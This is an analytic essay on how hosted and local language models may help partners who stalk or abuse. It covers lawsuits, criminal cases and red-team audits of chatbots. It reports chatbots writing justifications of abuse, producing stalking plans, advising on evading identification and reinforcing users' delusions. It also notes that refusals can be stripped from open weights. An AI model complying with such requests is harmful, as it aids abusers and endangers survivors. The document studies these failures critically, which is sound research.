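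Money seems a weaker obstacle. The pages in *The Web of Abuse* often recommended an option that was both affordable and powerful, and the most common tactics were free. A local model costs more, at least for an abuser who does not already own a suitable computer.

There is little evidence on how much time buyers spend reading the data they collect, because no study or leak shows how much of it they read. One example from Bellini, which combines quotations from several participants, describes a man who set up a home security system to notify him whenever his partner left the house. The alert already saves him from watching the camera, so a language model would add little. Messages are different because an ordinary alert can show that one has arrived but not whether it matters, so he still has to read them himself, as the man with the shared laptop did.

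The typical abuser in *A Stalker's Paradise* needs only ordinary menus, so a lack of skill mainly prevents unusual tactics. Before publishing, Bellini asked two security experts and two representatives of the programmes whether the article might teach abusers anything, and they agreed that the attacks were already widely known. Programme staff nevertheless worry about participants learning from each other, and they interrupt when someone starts to explain a method. Bellini notes that no study has shown that bringing abusers together increases the risk.

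### Whether a model adds skill

A language model adds little to tactics that require almost no skill, and abusers can already get help with the others from sellers, search engines and forums. The argument that it still helps them is that it answers immediately, in private, and about their own situation.

Speed is the least important advantage of a local model to an abuser, since a search engine is just as quick. Privacy matters more. A forum post is public, a search may leave a record with the search company, and buying an app leaves an email address and part of a card number with a business that may leak them. A local model leaves no record with any company. This matters to an abuser worried about being identified, though the leaks suggest that a great many buyers were willing to hand over their details anyway.

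The strongest argument that local models would help abusers is that a model can adapt its answers to the user. A third of the pages in *The Web of Abuse* listed and compared tools without showing how to set them up. A man who gets stuck can ask a forum and wait, or give up. A model can keep answering his questions, and it is not paid for each app he installs. It might also correct a man who believes his own boast that he can steer Wi-Fi waves, which would make him more dangerous. The added skill would therefore go mostly to determined but confused people, and there is no good estimate of how many abusers fit that description.

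Perpetrators do not need to run a model at home to get this advantage. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. If hosted chatbots often help with such requests, a local model gives perpetrators more privacy but no more skill.

Forums also offer an audience and reports from users who have tried something themselves, which a model can't easily replace. Forum users occasionally object to what a poster wants to do. On two of the five Quora pages in *The Web of Abuse*, they rebuked people who asked how to spy on a partner. A man who consults a model on his own computer avoids that rebuke, and nobody else learns what he is planning.

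Little is known about what abusers now say about chatbots, and the nearest evidence concerns ordinary couples. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) draws on Reddit posts and press articles about people who bring a chatbot into their relationship. It describes people using AI to interpret a partner's behaviour and draft replies, sometimes without the partner knowing. One Reddit user complains that her partner consults ChatGPT first whenever they argue, and a man quoted in *Vice* felt ambushed by a robot's opinions. None of this is abuse in itself, and people who post complaints are a self-selected group. But the paper shows that some people already use chatbots in these ways without taking on a technical project.

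Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people are also going through their partners' AI chat histories and finding painful secrets. If a survivor asks a hosted chatbot how to leave safely, the question may stay in an account that her partner can open, and he can read it without running a model himself.

AI message summaries built into a monitoring app could matter more than anything abusers do with a separate model, because every buyer would get them without owning a powerful computer. Whether sellers offer this feature can't be learned from customer lists, which record who paid.

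Researchers could repeat the 2020 forum studies on recent posts to see whether abusers have started using chatbots. This would work only while abusers still ask each other for advice. If some ask a local model instead, they will stop posting, and researchers could mistake the drop in requests for a drop in abuse.

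## Court cases and reported incidents involving AI

Abusers' questions to each other can be read in forum posts, but their questions to a chatbot usually come to light only when a survivor goes to the police, sues or publishes her own account. A handful of such cases now involve generative AI, and the facts are better established in some than in others. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations. A criminal charge means a prosecutor thinks the evidence is good enough for a trial, and a guilty plea or a verdict settles what the defendant did. The claims in the most detailed case about a former partner are still only allegations.

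### Doe v. OpenAI

On April 9, 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in San Francisco. *Complaint* (2026), filed by her law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that her former boyfriend came to believe, after months of heavy use of the hosted model GPT-4o, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. The former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, is not a party to the case. According to the complaint, Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, and he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

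Doe alleges that after she ended the relationship, her former partner used GPT-4o to produce dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. Several cited a nonexistent reference style whose name suggested the American Psychological Association. He sent reports to her family, friends, managers and business associates, and to his own family.

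Doe told OpenAI that he could not have produced so much without automated tools. If she is right, the model reduced the time he needed to write long documents and the skill he needed to make them look professional. He needed no access to her accounts, and he already knew whom to send the reports to. Other things she accuses him of, such as imitating her company email address and disclosing private medical information, did not require a model.

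Her evidence that a chatbot wrote the reports is good. She has copies, and he described one of them to OpenAI as "AI scientific research". But her lawyers had not seen his conversations with ChatGPT when they wrote the complaint. They relied on what he had sent her, his own descriptions, changes in his behaviour, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her. This is weak support for the claim that GPT-4o turned him against her, because the model may only have put an existing grievance into clinical language. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats has even less support. The only example in the complaint's account of the threats is a message suggesting that Doe might be dead. He allegedly used ChatGPT to encode the message before sending it to her and her family, but he could have encoded it without AI.

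The complaint also describes several chances that OpenAI had to act. On August 28, 2025, the company closed the man's account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons", and it rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account, apologised and wrote that the closure was a mistake. Doe's lawyers say a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The titles come from a screenshot he sent Doe around September 25, four weeks later, so those conversations may not have existed when the account was reviewed.

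The titles may also be less sinister than they look. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, though he calls this guesswork. The man's theories could also have set off the weapons flag, and if so, OpenAI may have been right to reverse it.

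Even if the earlier alarm was false, that would not explain how OpenAI handled the messages that followed. Within days the man emailed its safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name, and the team replied with help on signing in. On November 13 Doe wrote to the company, identified him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI's support desk replied the next day that this was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. OpenAI's rules already prohibited harassment and scoring people on their behaviour or personal traits.

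Over the following weeks he left Doe threatening voicemails, and on January 6, 2026, he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies, for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there, and on April 8 the court dismissed the charges and released him, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). A separate warrant accused him of harassment and stalking, but no criminal court has decided what he did to Doe.

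### The order to keep the account blocked

In that application, Doe's lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI do five things:

- keep the man off ChatGPT
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to return
- warn the police and anyone else whom his conversations showed to be in danger
- preserve the conversations and hand them over

OpenAI had by then agreed only to suspend his accounts and take some steps against new ones. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the conversations by April 17 (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). It is unclear what the court decided in May.

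For a temporary order, a California court considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm to each side in the meantime, so the order does not mean that the judge believed every allegation. Losing a chatbot for three weeks is a small harm compared with the threats Doe described.

OpenAI objected that a ban from the whole platform could violate the man's right to free speech. Volokh shares the concern, partly because nobody heard the man's side, but sees no such problem if OpenAI chooses to close an account. A survivor may therefore find it easier to persuade a company to close an account than to get a court to order it, provided the company answers her.

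Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI also said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe had written to the company almost five months earlier. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, officially because fewer people were using it.

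Suspending the account did not stop the man from contacting Doe. Her lawyers told Volokh (2026, *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?*) that he had contacted her immediately after his release and that she now had armed security.

If he had run a model at home, OpenAI would have had no account to flag, restore or suspend. The reports would probably have been no worse in quality, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a good home computer can now run a model nearly as good as the best chatbots of late 2025. Doe would have lost little before April 2026, because OpenAI's controls had done little for her until then. The larger loss would have been the conversations, which her lawyers wanted so they could learn what he was planning and support a longer protective order. The only copy would have been on his computer, if he had kept one.

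In a second, similar lawsuit, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 5, 2026. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he alleges ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him, and that he survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that he accuses the chatbot of feeding her false belief that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. This case also involves a hosted model, and its claims are also only allegations.

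In both lawsuits, the person accused of abuse allegedly felt like the victim and told the chatbot so. The Decoder cites a study in *Science* which found that language models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do, even when those actions are harmful or illegal. Language models in general have this trait, so an abuser who switched to a local model could well encounter it there too.

### A partner who had conversations "analysed"

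The man with the shared laptop wanted a summary of his partner's messages. In *Chapter One*, a survivor who writes as jessmaeve describes a partner of 23 years who went further. He required her to give friends and family a phone number on which every call was recorded and transcribed. He then pasted transcripts, fragments of texts and pieces of her writing into ChatGPT and asked whether she was manipulative, narcissistic or hiding something.

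He confronted her with the chatbot's answers, treating a pause during a call as evasion and mismatched dates as proof. She says he rehearsed interrogations with the chatbot beforehand. When she was too frightened to speak, he called her silence abuse. She does not blame the software for his behaviour: "The AI didn’t cause this; it furnished the language for it". He was also physically and sexually violent and controlled her money, none of which depended on a chatbot.

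As the laptop example predicted, a model can save an abuser time by going through years of calls and journals. But in her account, the model's apparent authority mattered at least as much. He could present his suspicions as the verdict of an impartial machine, and she had no way to challenge it. The scores in the Doe reports could serve the same purpose with people who had never met him. In both cases, a fluent mistake helps an abuser just as much as a correct answer, and perhaps more, because the survivor cannot explain something that never happened.

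This is one person's account, without her partner's side, and she mentions no court ruling. She writes that lawyers and police often dismissed the part about AI. The account is specific, though, and closely resembles what Doe describes.

ChatGPT is hosted, so OpenAI could have seen these requests. But jessmaeve says he also built a "custom model" to comb through her journals, poems and essays, and she doesn't say where it ran. It was most likely a customised version of ChatGPT, which users can set up without programming, but it could have been a local model.

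Journalists have also reported milder cases. In Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a husband describes a text in which his ten-year-old son, who had overheard an argument, begged his parents not to divorce. His wife asked ChatGPT to write the reply. This is not abuse by itself, but such use could be part of coercive control, depending on the rest of the relationship. A company that saw only the request could not easily tell.

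### The messages a Florida woman says she never sent

Melissa Sims, a nurse in Florida, came home after a breakup in late 2024, found the house damaged and called 911. Her former boyfriend told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him. They arrested her for domestic battery, and she was ordered to have no contact with him, WFTV reports. Police later jailed her for allegedly breaking that order after he produced a text message that appeared to come from her. She says he fabricated it with AI. WFTV reports that she spent 24 hours in jail, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379* says two days. She told LaGrone, in *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, that she thought about suicide there for the first time in her life.

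Prosecutors reportedly dropped the charge over the message in early 2025, and Sims was reportedly acquitted of battery that December. Both reports come from The Gentle Light's *Innocent woman jailed after alleged fake AI texts*, a short news summary, so these outcomes are less certain than the arrests.

The use of AI is the least certain part. WFTV reports only that investigators concluded the evidence "may have been" fabricated with it. Nobody has publicly identified a model, so it is impossible to say whether one was used, or whether it was hosted or local. People could fake text messages long before chatbots, so skill was hardly the limiting factor. NBC Miami's *Woman Allegedly Faked Threatening Texts to Get Restraining Order Against Man* reports that prosecutors accuse a 25-year-old of doing so after meeting a man on a dating app, apparently without AI. The greater obstacle is that the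 phone company may have no record of a faked message, and running a model at home would not change that. Officials reportedly did check phone records in Sims's case.

Such tools can also help an abuser who has not used them, because he can claim that real messages are fake. Boca Post's *Boca Raton Man Arrested on Cyberstalking Charge* reports that police in Boca Raton, Florida, arrested a man on a charge of sending threats to his former girlfriend. He suggested that she might have made the messages with AI "somehow". A judge found enough evidence for the case to go forward, and the charge was still pending when the article appeared. How much this defence helps him depends on the rules of proof, but it is easy to try, and a survivor may now have to show that real messages are genuine.

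### Two convictions

Defendants in two American prosecutions have pleaded guilty, which settled the main facts. In April 2026 James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, admitted cyberstalking, publishing AI-made sexual images of real people and an offence involving sexual images of children, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

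Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler harassed at least six women. He had dated at least two of them, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. He used AI to make sexual videos of one victim and sent them to her co-workers. He also messaged the women's mothers and threatened to circulate images unless they sent him real ones. During this time, one of the women confided in him as a friend, and he offered to keep his phone on for her at all times. Local police arrested him and served him with an order to stay away from her. Three months later, her co-worker began receiving the images.

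Strahler's phone had more than 24 AI platforms and gave him access to more than 100 models described as web-based, so most or all of them ran on remote servers. They generated images, not text. Beck infers from the number that Strahler sought out services meant for sexual material. Many of these services evidently did not stop him, and an abuser with access to that many models has little reason to run one locally. Investigators found 2,400 images and videos on the phone, and could have found them there wherever the models had run.

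In the other case, James Florence, a computer professional in Massachusetts, targeted women he knew, some of them friends or relatives but none of them a partner. He met one of them, a university professor, through a mutual friend, according to Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*.

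Florence had been impersonating women since 2008, using more than 60 accounts. He posted fake sexual images of them with their home addresses and urged strangers to make contact. Late in the campaign he set up at least three chatbots with one woman's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots had sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to find her. GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* reports that court documents seen by the Guardian place the chatbots on websites where users design their own characters. The models were therefore hosted rather than run locally.

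Florence had impersonated women and sent strangers to them for years without AI. The chatbots saved him the time of talking to each stranger, and could keep talking while he slept. An abusive former partner could do the same, and would probably know more about the woman. The harm can outlast a prison sentence, since many of Florence's victims still hear from people who saw what he posted.

In another case, prosecutors have charged a man with stalking women, some of whom he met through gyms and fitness studios. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that he allegedly said ChatGPT had told him to keep messaging women and to go where a future wife might be. These are allegations, and the evidence for the chatbot's advice is his own account.

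### What researchers found when they looked for cases

The widest search for such abuse comes from McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they reviewed research, reported incidents, company policies and law, interviewed 15 experts, and held a workshop on a draft. They did not interview survivors, because they had too little time and money to do it safely. They relied instead on organisations that support survivors, including Refuge, and on accounts that survivors had published. They divide the abuse into four types:

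| Type | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse itself, against its own user | An AI companion sends unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user abuse someone else | Detailed guidance on stalking |
| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse with the user | Role-play of rape |
| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses or trivialises abuse | Agreement with a myth about rape |

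The enabled type matters most for abuse by a partner. It covers the reports about Doe and Florence's chatbots, though Florence wasn't a partner. The normalising type fits part of what jessmaeve describes, where the chatbot's answers matched what her partner already believed. A single conversation can fall under both types, which makes cases hard to count by type.

Of more than 2,300 studies, the study found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and this kind of violence. Half of the 12 concerned one product, the companion app Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and five had been peer reviewed. Four recent policy reports added evidence of harm. The study's case studies cover ChatGPT, Grok, Character.AI and Replika, all hosted services. One of the best-known incidents it cites did not involve a partner. In that case, a man set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow after conversations with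 an AI "girlfriend".

McGlynn and colleagues argue that help from a chatbot is "markedly more dangerous" than earlier abuse through technology because the advice is so detailed and personal, and that it speeds up the path from curiosity to abuse. The first claim is plausible, but 12 mostly dated studies and interviews with experts cannot show how fast anyone escalates. Researchers would need to compare abusers who use chatbots with similar abusers who do not, and nobody seems to have done so. The study is better evidence that several kinds of harm exist than of how often they occur.

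### Why no known case involves a local model

The cases differ in how anyone came to know that AI was involved:

| Case | Status of the claim about AI | Model | How the use of AI became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe's former boyfriend | Allegation in a lawsuit | Hosted | He sent her the reports |
| Gates's estranged wife | Allegation in a lawsuit | Hosted | Her husband's lawsuit |
| Partner of jessmaeve | Survivor's published account | Hosted, with one unclear detail | He confronted her with the answers |
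| Sims's former boyfriend | Allegation, partly supported by investigators | Unknown, if any | She denied writing the message |
| Strahler | Guilty plea | Mostly or entirely hosted | Complaints to police and a search of his phone |
| Florence (not a partner) | Guilty plea | Hosted | Criminal investigation |
| Man accused of stalking women from gyms | Criminal charge | Hosted | His own statements |

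The absence of provider records can only partly explain why there are no known cases involving local models. Doe only learned that OpenAI had flagged the man because he copied her on his emails, and her lawyers say the company warned no one. Several of the other cases came to light because an abuser showed off what a chatbot had written or because police examined his phone, and both could happen with a local model. If most abusers who use AI used local models, at least one such case would probably have surfaced by now.

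The evidence cannot support much more than that. The model was hosted, or almost certainly hosted, in six of the seven cases. If one in five abusers who use AI ran a local model, a random sample of six would still include only hosted models about one time in four. If four in ten did, this would happen about one time in twenty.

The six cases are far from a random sample. Two are known because someone sued OpenAI, and a survivor whose abuser used a downloaded model would have no comparable company to sue, or at least a much harder case. Journalists are also more interested in ChatGPT than in software few readers have heard of. Police who search a computer look for threats, images and stolen data, and they may not think a language model, which is a legal file, is worth recording. Even cases that reach the police may go no further. Experts told Michigan Public that prosecuting abuse that involves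 AI is getting harder (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

Private uses, such as summarising a partner's messages, are as likely to be missing from this list as from surveys of survivors. This is nearly as true for hosted models as for local ones, because a provider's records help only if someone checks them. These cases are therefore much better evidence about reports, images and threats, which reach other people, than about reading and monitoring.

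Courts are also slow. Strahler pleaded guilty about ten months after his federal arrest, and Florence about seven months after his. The conduct in nearly all of these cases ended by January 2026. The most capable model known to fit on a good home computer came out in August 2026. If police arrested someone in autumn 2026 for misusing it, a guilty plea would probably not follow until spring or summer 2027.

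## Audits of whether models help an abuser

Audits provide evidence sooner than court cases do. Researchers write requests an abuser might make, send them to a model and record whether it complies. The audits relevant to partner abuse consistently show that hosted chatbots often comply. They provide much less evidence about whether the answers help an abuser.

### Requests to justify abuse

The largest audit covers six systems. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested Mistral Small 2512, Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT 5.2, Qwen 3 Next 80B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat in December 2025. Every request asked for a short first-person text in which a man explains to a woman why his digital abuse of her is justified. The requests varied in four ways:

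- the relationship, from wife or live-in partner to stranger (five levels)
- the abuse: sharing intimate images, tracking, repeated sexual messages, or threats (four types)
- whether she had ever consented, and whether she had withdrawn her consent (four levels)
- how far she had resisted, from going quiet to blocking him or consulting a lawyer (four levels)

These combine into 320 scenarios. The researchers worded each scenario in five ways, so every system received 1,600 requests, each in a new conversation.

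Four of the systems refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT refused 91.1% and Claude 96.6%. Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as compliant even if it came with a warning, because an abuser can delete the warning and send the rest. This rule matters most for Claude, which attached a warning to 43 of its 54 compliant answers. Excluding those answers lowers its compliance rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

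ChatGPT and Claude complied mainly with requests about a current partner. The table shows how many of the 320 requests at each level of relationship they complied with.

| Relationship in the request | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wife or live-in partner | 49 (15.3%) | 30 (9.4%) |
| Long-term partner | 61 (19.1%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| Former partner | 7 (2.2%) | 7 (2.2%) |
| Someone he has started dating | 14 (4.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |
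| Stranger | 11 (3.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |

ChatGPT complied less often for a former partner than for a stranger, so the weakness Lyu and colleagues found does not clearly extend to the period after a separation, when messages matter most to an abuser.

ChatGPT's compliance did not fall steadily as the woman's resistance increased. It complied with 82 of 400 requests when she had only gone quiet, 9 when she had clearly told the man to stop, and 36 when she had blocked him or consulted a lawyer. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a partial fall, from 20.5% to 9.0%, and do not discuss the lower figure in between. Claude complied with only one of 400 requests at the highest level of resistance.

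### Changing only the relationship

To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers built 300 matched pairs of requests for each system. The two requests in a pair differed only in how they described the woman, for example as "my wife" or "my partner" in one and "a stranger" or "a woman I just met" in the other. If the description made no difference, a system would comply about equally often with both versions.

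ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the woman was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The other four systems complied with nearly every request, so the comparison could not show a difference for them.

Lyu and colleagues drew the 300 pairs more heavily from scenarios in which they had already seen systems comply. Claude refuses so often that 300 random requests would have produced only about ten compliant answers, too few to compare. This enriched sample makes a difference easier to detect, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Claude complies overall. Across the full set of requests, Claude refused more than nine in ten of those about a wife or live-in partner, so the ratio of 10.8 does not mean that it usually helps an abusive husband.

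Enrichment could also exaggerate the ratio, because most of the known failures already involved partners. Lyu and colleagues reply that the weighting does not bias their statistical test, which uses only pairs in which the two answers differ. This does not fully answer the objection, because the choice of scenarios affects which pairs differ. However, the gaps are at least as wide in the balanced set of 1,600 requests. In that set, ChatGPT complied with 17.2% of requests about a wife or long-term partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger, a ratio of five. Claude complied with 6.7% and 0.3%, a ratio of more than 20, though that ratio rests on a single compliant answer about a stranger.

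The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain, especially for Claude. Lyu and colleagues do not give the counts behind the two ratios. For instance, a ratio of 10.8 could come from 43 compliant answers about partners and four about strangers, and two more about strangers would reduce it to about seven.

Lyu and colleagues use the term "Domestic Unprotected Zone" for the set of requests for which naming a partner lowers a model's resistance. They compare this to the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider's 1991 argument that the law had long treated violence at home as a private matter and set a higher bar for stepping in. They suggest the lower resistance may arise because writing about couples mixes harmless and harmful behaviour so closely that a model cannot separate them, or because words such as "wife" carry associations with reconciliation and legitimate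 authority.

A more ordinary explanation is that couples often share their locations and passwords, so a request about tracking a wife is more likely to be innocent than one about tracking a stranger. This fits Claude's results, since 37 of its 54 compliant answers concerned tracking. But it doesn't justify those answers, because the requests also described whether the woman had agreed, and in 23 of the 54 she never had.

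Models may also have refused some of the versions involving a stranger partly because the situation was unlikely, as when a man cites a stranger's earlier consent.

The scoring is also a reason for some caution. A small language model sorted about 85% of the 9,600 answers, and a researcher checked the rest. Lyu and colleagues tested this classifier on only 24 answers, nine of them refusals, and report that it recognised 93% of the refusals. A single run on nine refusals could give 89% or 100% but nothing in between, so the figure may be an average over several runs. Two people checked all 196 compliant answers from ChatGPT and Claude and agreed on every one. Nobody checked every answer labelled as a refusal, so the true compliance rates may be somewhat higher. Errors of this size would barely change the rates for the four systems that hardly ever refused.

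### A notice that made every system refuse

Lyu and colleagues then added a short notice before 320 of the requests. It cited the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and stated that any text supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. The six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests. The four permissive systems could evidently already refuse such requests, but did not treat them as harmful unless something in the request marked them that way.

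A company could put a notice like this in front of every conversation on its own servers, where the user can't remove it. It would need to test for side effects first, because the study did not try the notice on harmless requests. A system that responds more cautiously whenever abuse comes up might also refuse to help a survivor reply to her husband.

Every system acknowledged the harm when criticised for its answer, but the criticism had almost no lasting effect. When the researchers sent the original requests again in new conversations a week later, Claude complied with all 54 that it had complied with before, and ChatGPT with 140 of 142. A chatbot's apology does not change the model, so it is not evidence that the model is safe.

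### Which audited systems have downloadable weights

Lyu and colleagues write that they excluded open-weight models because they wanted to study services as companies run them, including any filters and default settings, rather than models in isolation. But at least two of their six systems are open-weight models that a company also hosts. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3 Next 80B in September 2025. The DeepSeek Chat service ran DeepSeek-V3.2 at the time of the test, and DeepSeek had published that model's weights earlier the same month. Mistral has released the weights of several models in its Small series, but it is unclear whether these include the version labelled 2512. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three.

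The exclusion therefore concerns how the researchers accessed the models, and their method makes even that distinction less clear. They sent requests through the companies' APIs, without the background instructions that a consumer app such as ChatGPT adds to each conversation, so their test was closer to the bare model than their stated aim suggests.

Of 1,600 requests, the hosted version of Qwen refused six and the hosted version of DeepSeek refused three, with whatever filters the companies had in place. A downloaded copy of the same weights lacks those filters, so it would presumably refuse no more often. For this kind of request, an abuser who switched from these services to a local copy would gain little except privacy.

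The audit included none of the 2026 models that run on a good home computer. Even with the usual compression, Qwen 3 Next 80B would need more than 40 gigabytes of memory, too much for a gaming graphics card, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is many times larger. All the requests were in English, and a year has passed since the systems were tested.

### Abusers' questions to chatbots built for survivors

Prakash and colleagues tested four chatbots to judge their advice to survivors. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are services built for people experiencing partner abuse, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The researchers collected many of their questions from Reddit and Quora. Some of these seemed to come from abusers, including one about whether any spyware worked on a particular phone. The researchers labelled 54 of their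 193 questions "potentially adversarial" and put those to the chatbots as well.

All four chatbots answered some of the prompts, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds. Prakash and colleagues find this particularly concerning in services designed for survivors.

The two-thirds figure is uncertain. The researchers read all of GPT-4o's answers but 49 from each of the other chatbots, only six of them to adversarial questions. They don't make clear whether "two-thirds" refers to those six or to all 54. If it refers to the six, each service answered four, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. They also don't report a rate for the two general models, so readers can't tell from this test whether Ruth and Aimee did worse than ChatGPT would have.

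Every question also came with an introduction written to suit a survivor. This gave the chatbots some reason to think that a person at risk was asking, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to someone who clearly intended abuse.

A survivor who fears spyware needs to know what it can do, and an abuser choosing spyware wants the same information. A general chatbot can partly avoid this problem, but Ruth, a chatbot for survivors, would fail many of the people it exists for if it refused every such question. Prakash and colleagues describe a related mistake that is easier to fix. Chatbots tend to treat parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them, and so recommend software that an abuser can install on an adult's phone.

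### Refuge's test

Refuge has also tested chatbots. Its staff asked how to stalk someone without her knowledge and how to post harmful material without being identified. Emma Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues in an interview that the chatbots gave "really harmful information" and, without being asked, suggested ways to avoid being traced. One suggestion was to look for like-minded people on a forum.

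Neither Pickering nor the study gives the number of questions or refusals, or the names of the chatbots. Refuge declined to name them for legal reasons, according to a Times article quoted in *Chatbots are being used to facilitate violence against women*, a post on the parenting forum Mumsnet (Imnobody4, 2026). Nobody outside Refuge can therefore repeat the test or check whether the companies have since fixed the problem. The test is good evidence that some hosted chatbots gave such help by early 2026, but it can't show how often they did.

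Refuge's test is more worrying than its small size would suggest because its questions were about how to avoid being identified. The risk of being identified is one of the few things that hold back an abuser who already has a phone and a grievance. Lyu and colleagues tested only whether a model would write something for him. But advice on staying anonymous helps an abuser only if he can follow it, and a survivor often knows who is writing to her anyway.

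McGlynn and colleagues describe another test, in which investigators asked a widely used hosted chatbot how a rejected former partner would stalk someone. It produced a plan in stages, the last of which covered physical violence. When the investigators asked about a university classmate and gave a few details about them, the chatbot also searched public information online, which made the plan more specific. Hussain's test of ChatGPT had similar results.

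### Willingness and usefulness

All of these tests measure whether a model answers, not how much its answers add to the risk. A model can answer every request and still only name a monitoring app that an abuser would have found on the first page of search results, where *The Web of Abuse* found such apps.

McGlynn and colleagues accept that search engines offer much of the same information, but they consider a chatbot's tailored answers worse. None of these tests compared a chatbot's answers with search results. Researchers could do so without involving abusers. They could give caseworkers a mix of chatbot answers and web pages, without revealing which was which, and ask how much each would help someone who wanted to do harm.

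The baseline for the messages in the audit by Lyu and colleagues is what a man can write himself. They draw on the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza's 1957 theory of how offenders excuse what they do, for example by denying that anyone was hurt or by blaming the victim. Making up such excuses used to take some effort, but Lyu and colleagues argue that an abuser can now use a model to produce a fluent one whenever he wants.

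A lack of excuses has probably stopped few abusers. Men in the programmes that Bellini studied played down their violence without any help, and users of infidelity forums have long given each other reasons to spy. Lyu and colleagues note that they measured whether the text was available, not whether anyone used it or found it persuasive.

Repetition is a better reason for concern. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* quotes Pickering as saying that chatbots can work around the clock, which "can just feel really relentless" for survivors. A man who writes one self-justifying message a week may be able to send one every evening if a model writes them. An audit that sends each request once can't measure this increase in the number of messages.

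Models can also give an abuser polished text, as the clinical-looking reports in the Doe lawsuit suggest. A compliant answer is therefore likely to help an abuser more when he wants to persuade other people than when he wants to wear down his partner, who already knows how he talks.

### What survives a download

A downloaded copy comes without the company's filters or added instructions, such as the legal notice, and users can alter open weights to remove the model's refusals.

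Some companies make little use of their controls. An employee of an unnamed technology company told McGlynn and colleagues that the company treats chatbot conversations as private and scans them only for child sexual abuse material. Survivors lose little protection when an abuser leaves such a service for a local model. Where a model rarely refused to justify abuse even when hosted, there were also almost no refusals for a user to remove.

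Harmful knowledge is harder to teach a model if it was filtered out of the training data than if the model only had safeguards added after training. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text on topics related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, or more than 200 million words. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, with no measurable loss of other abilities.

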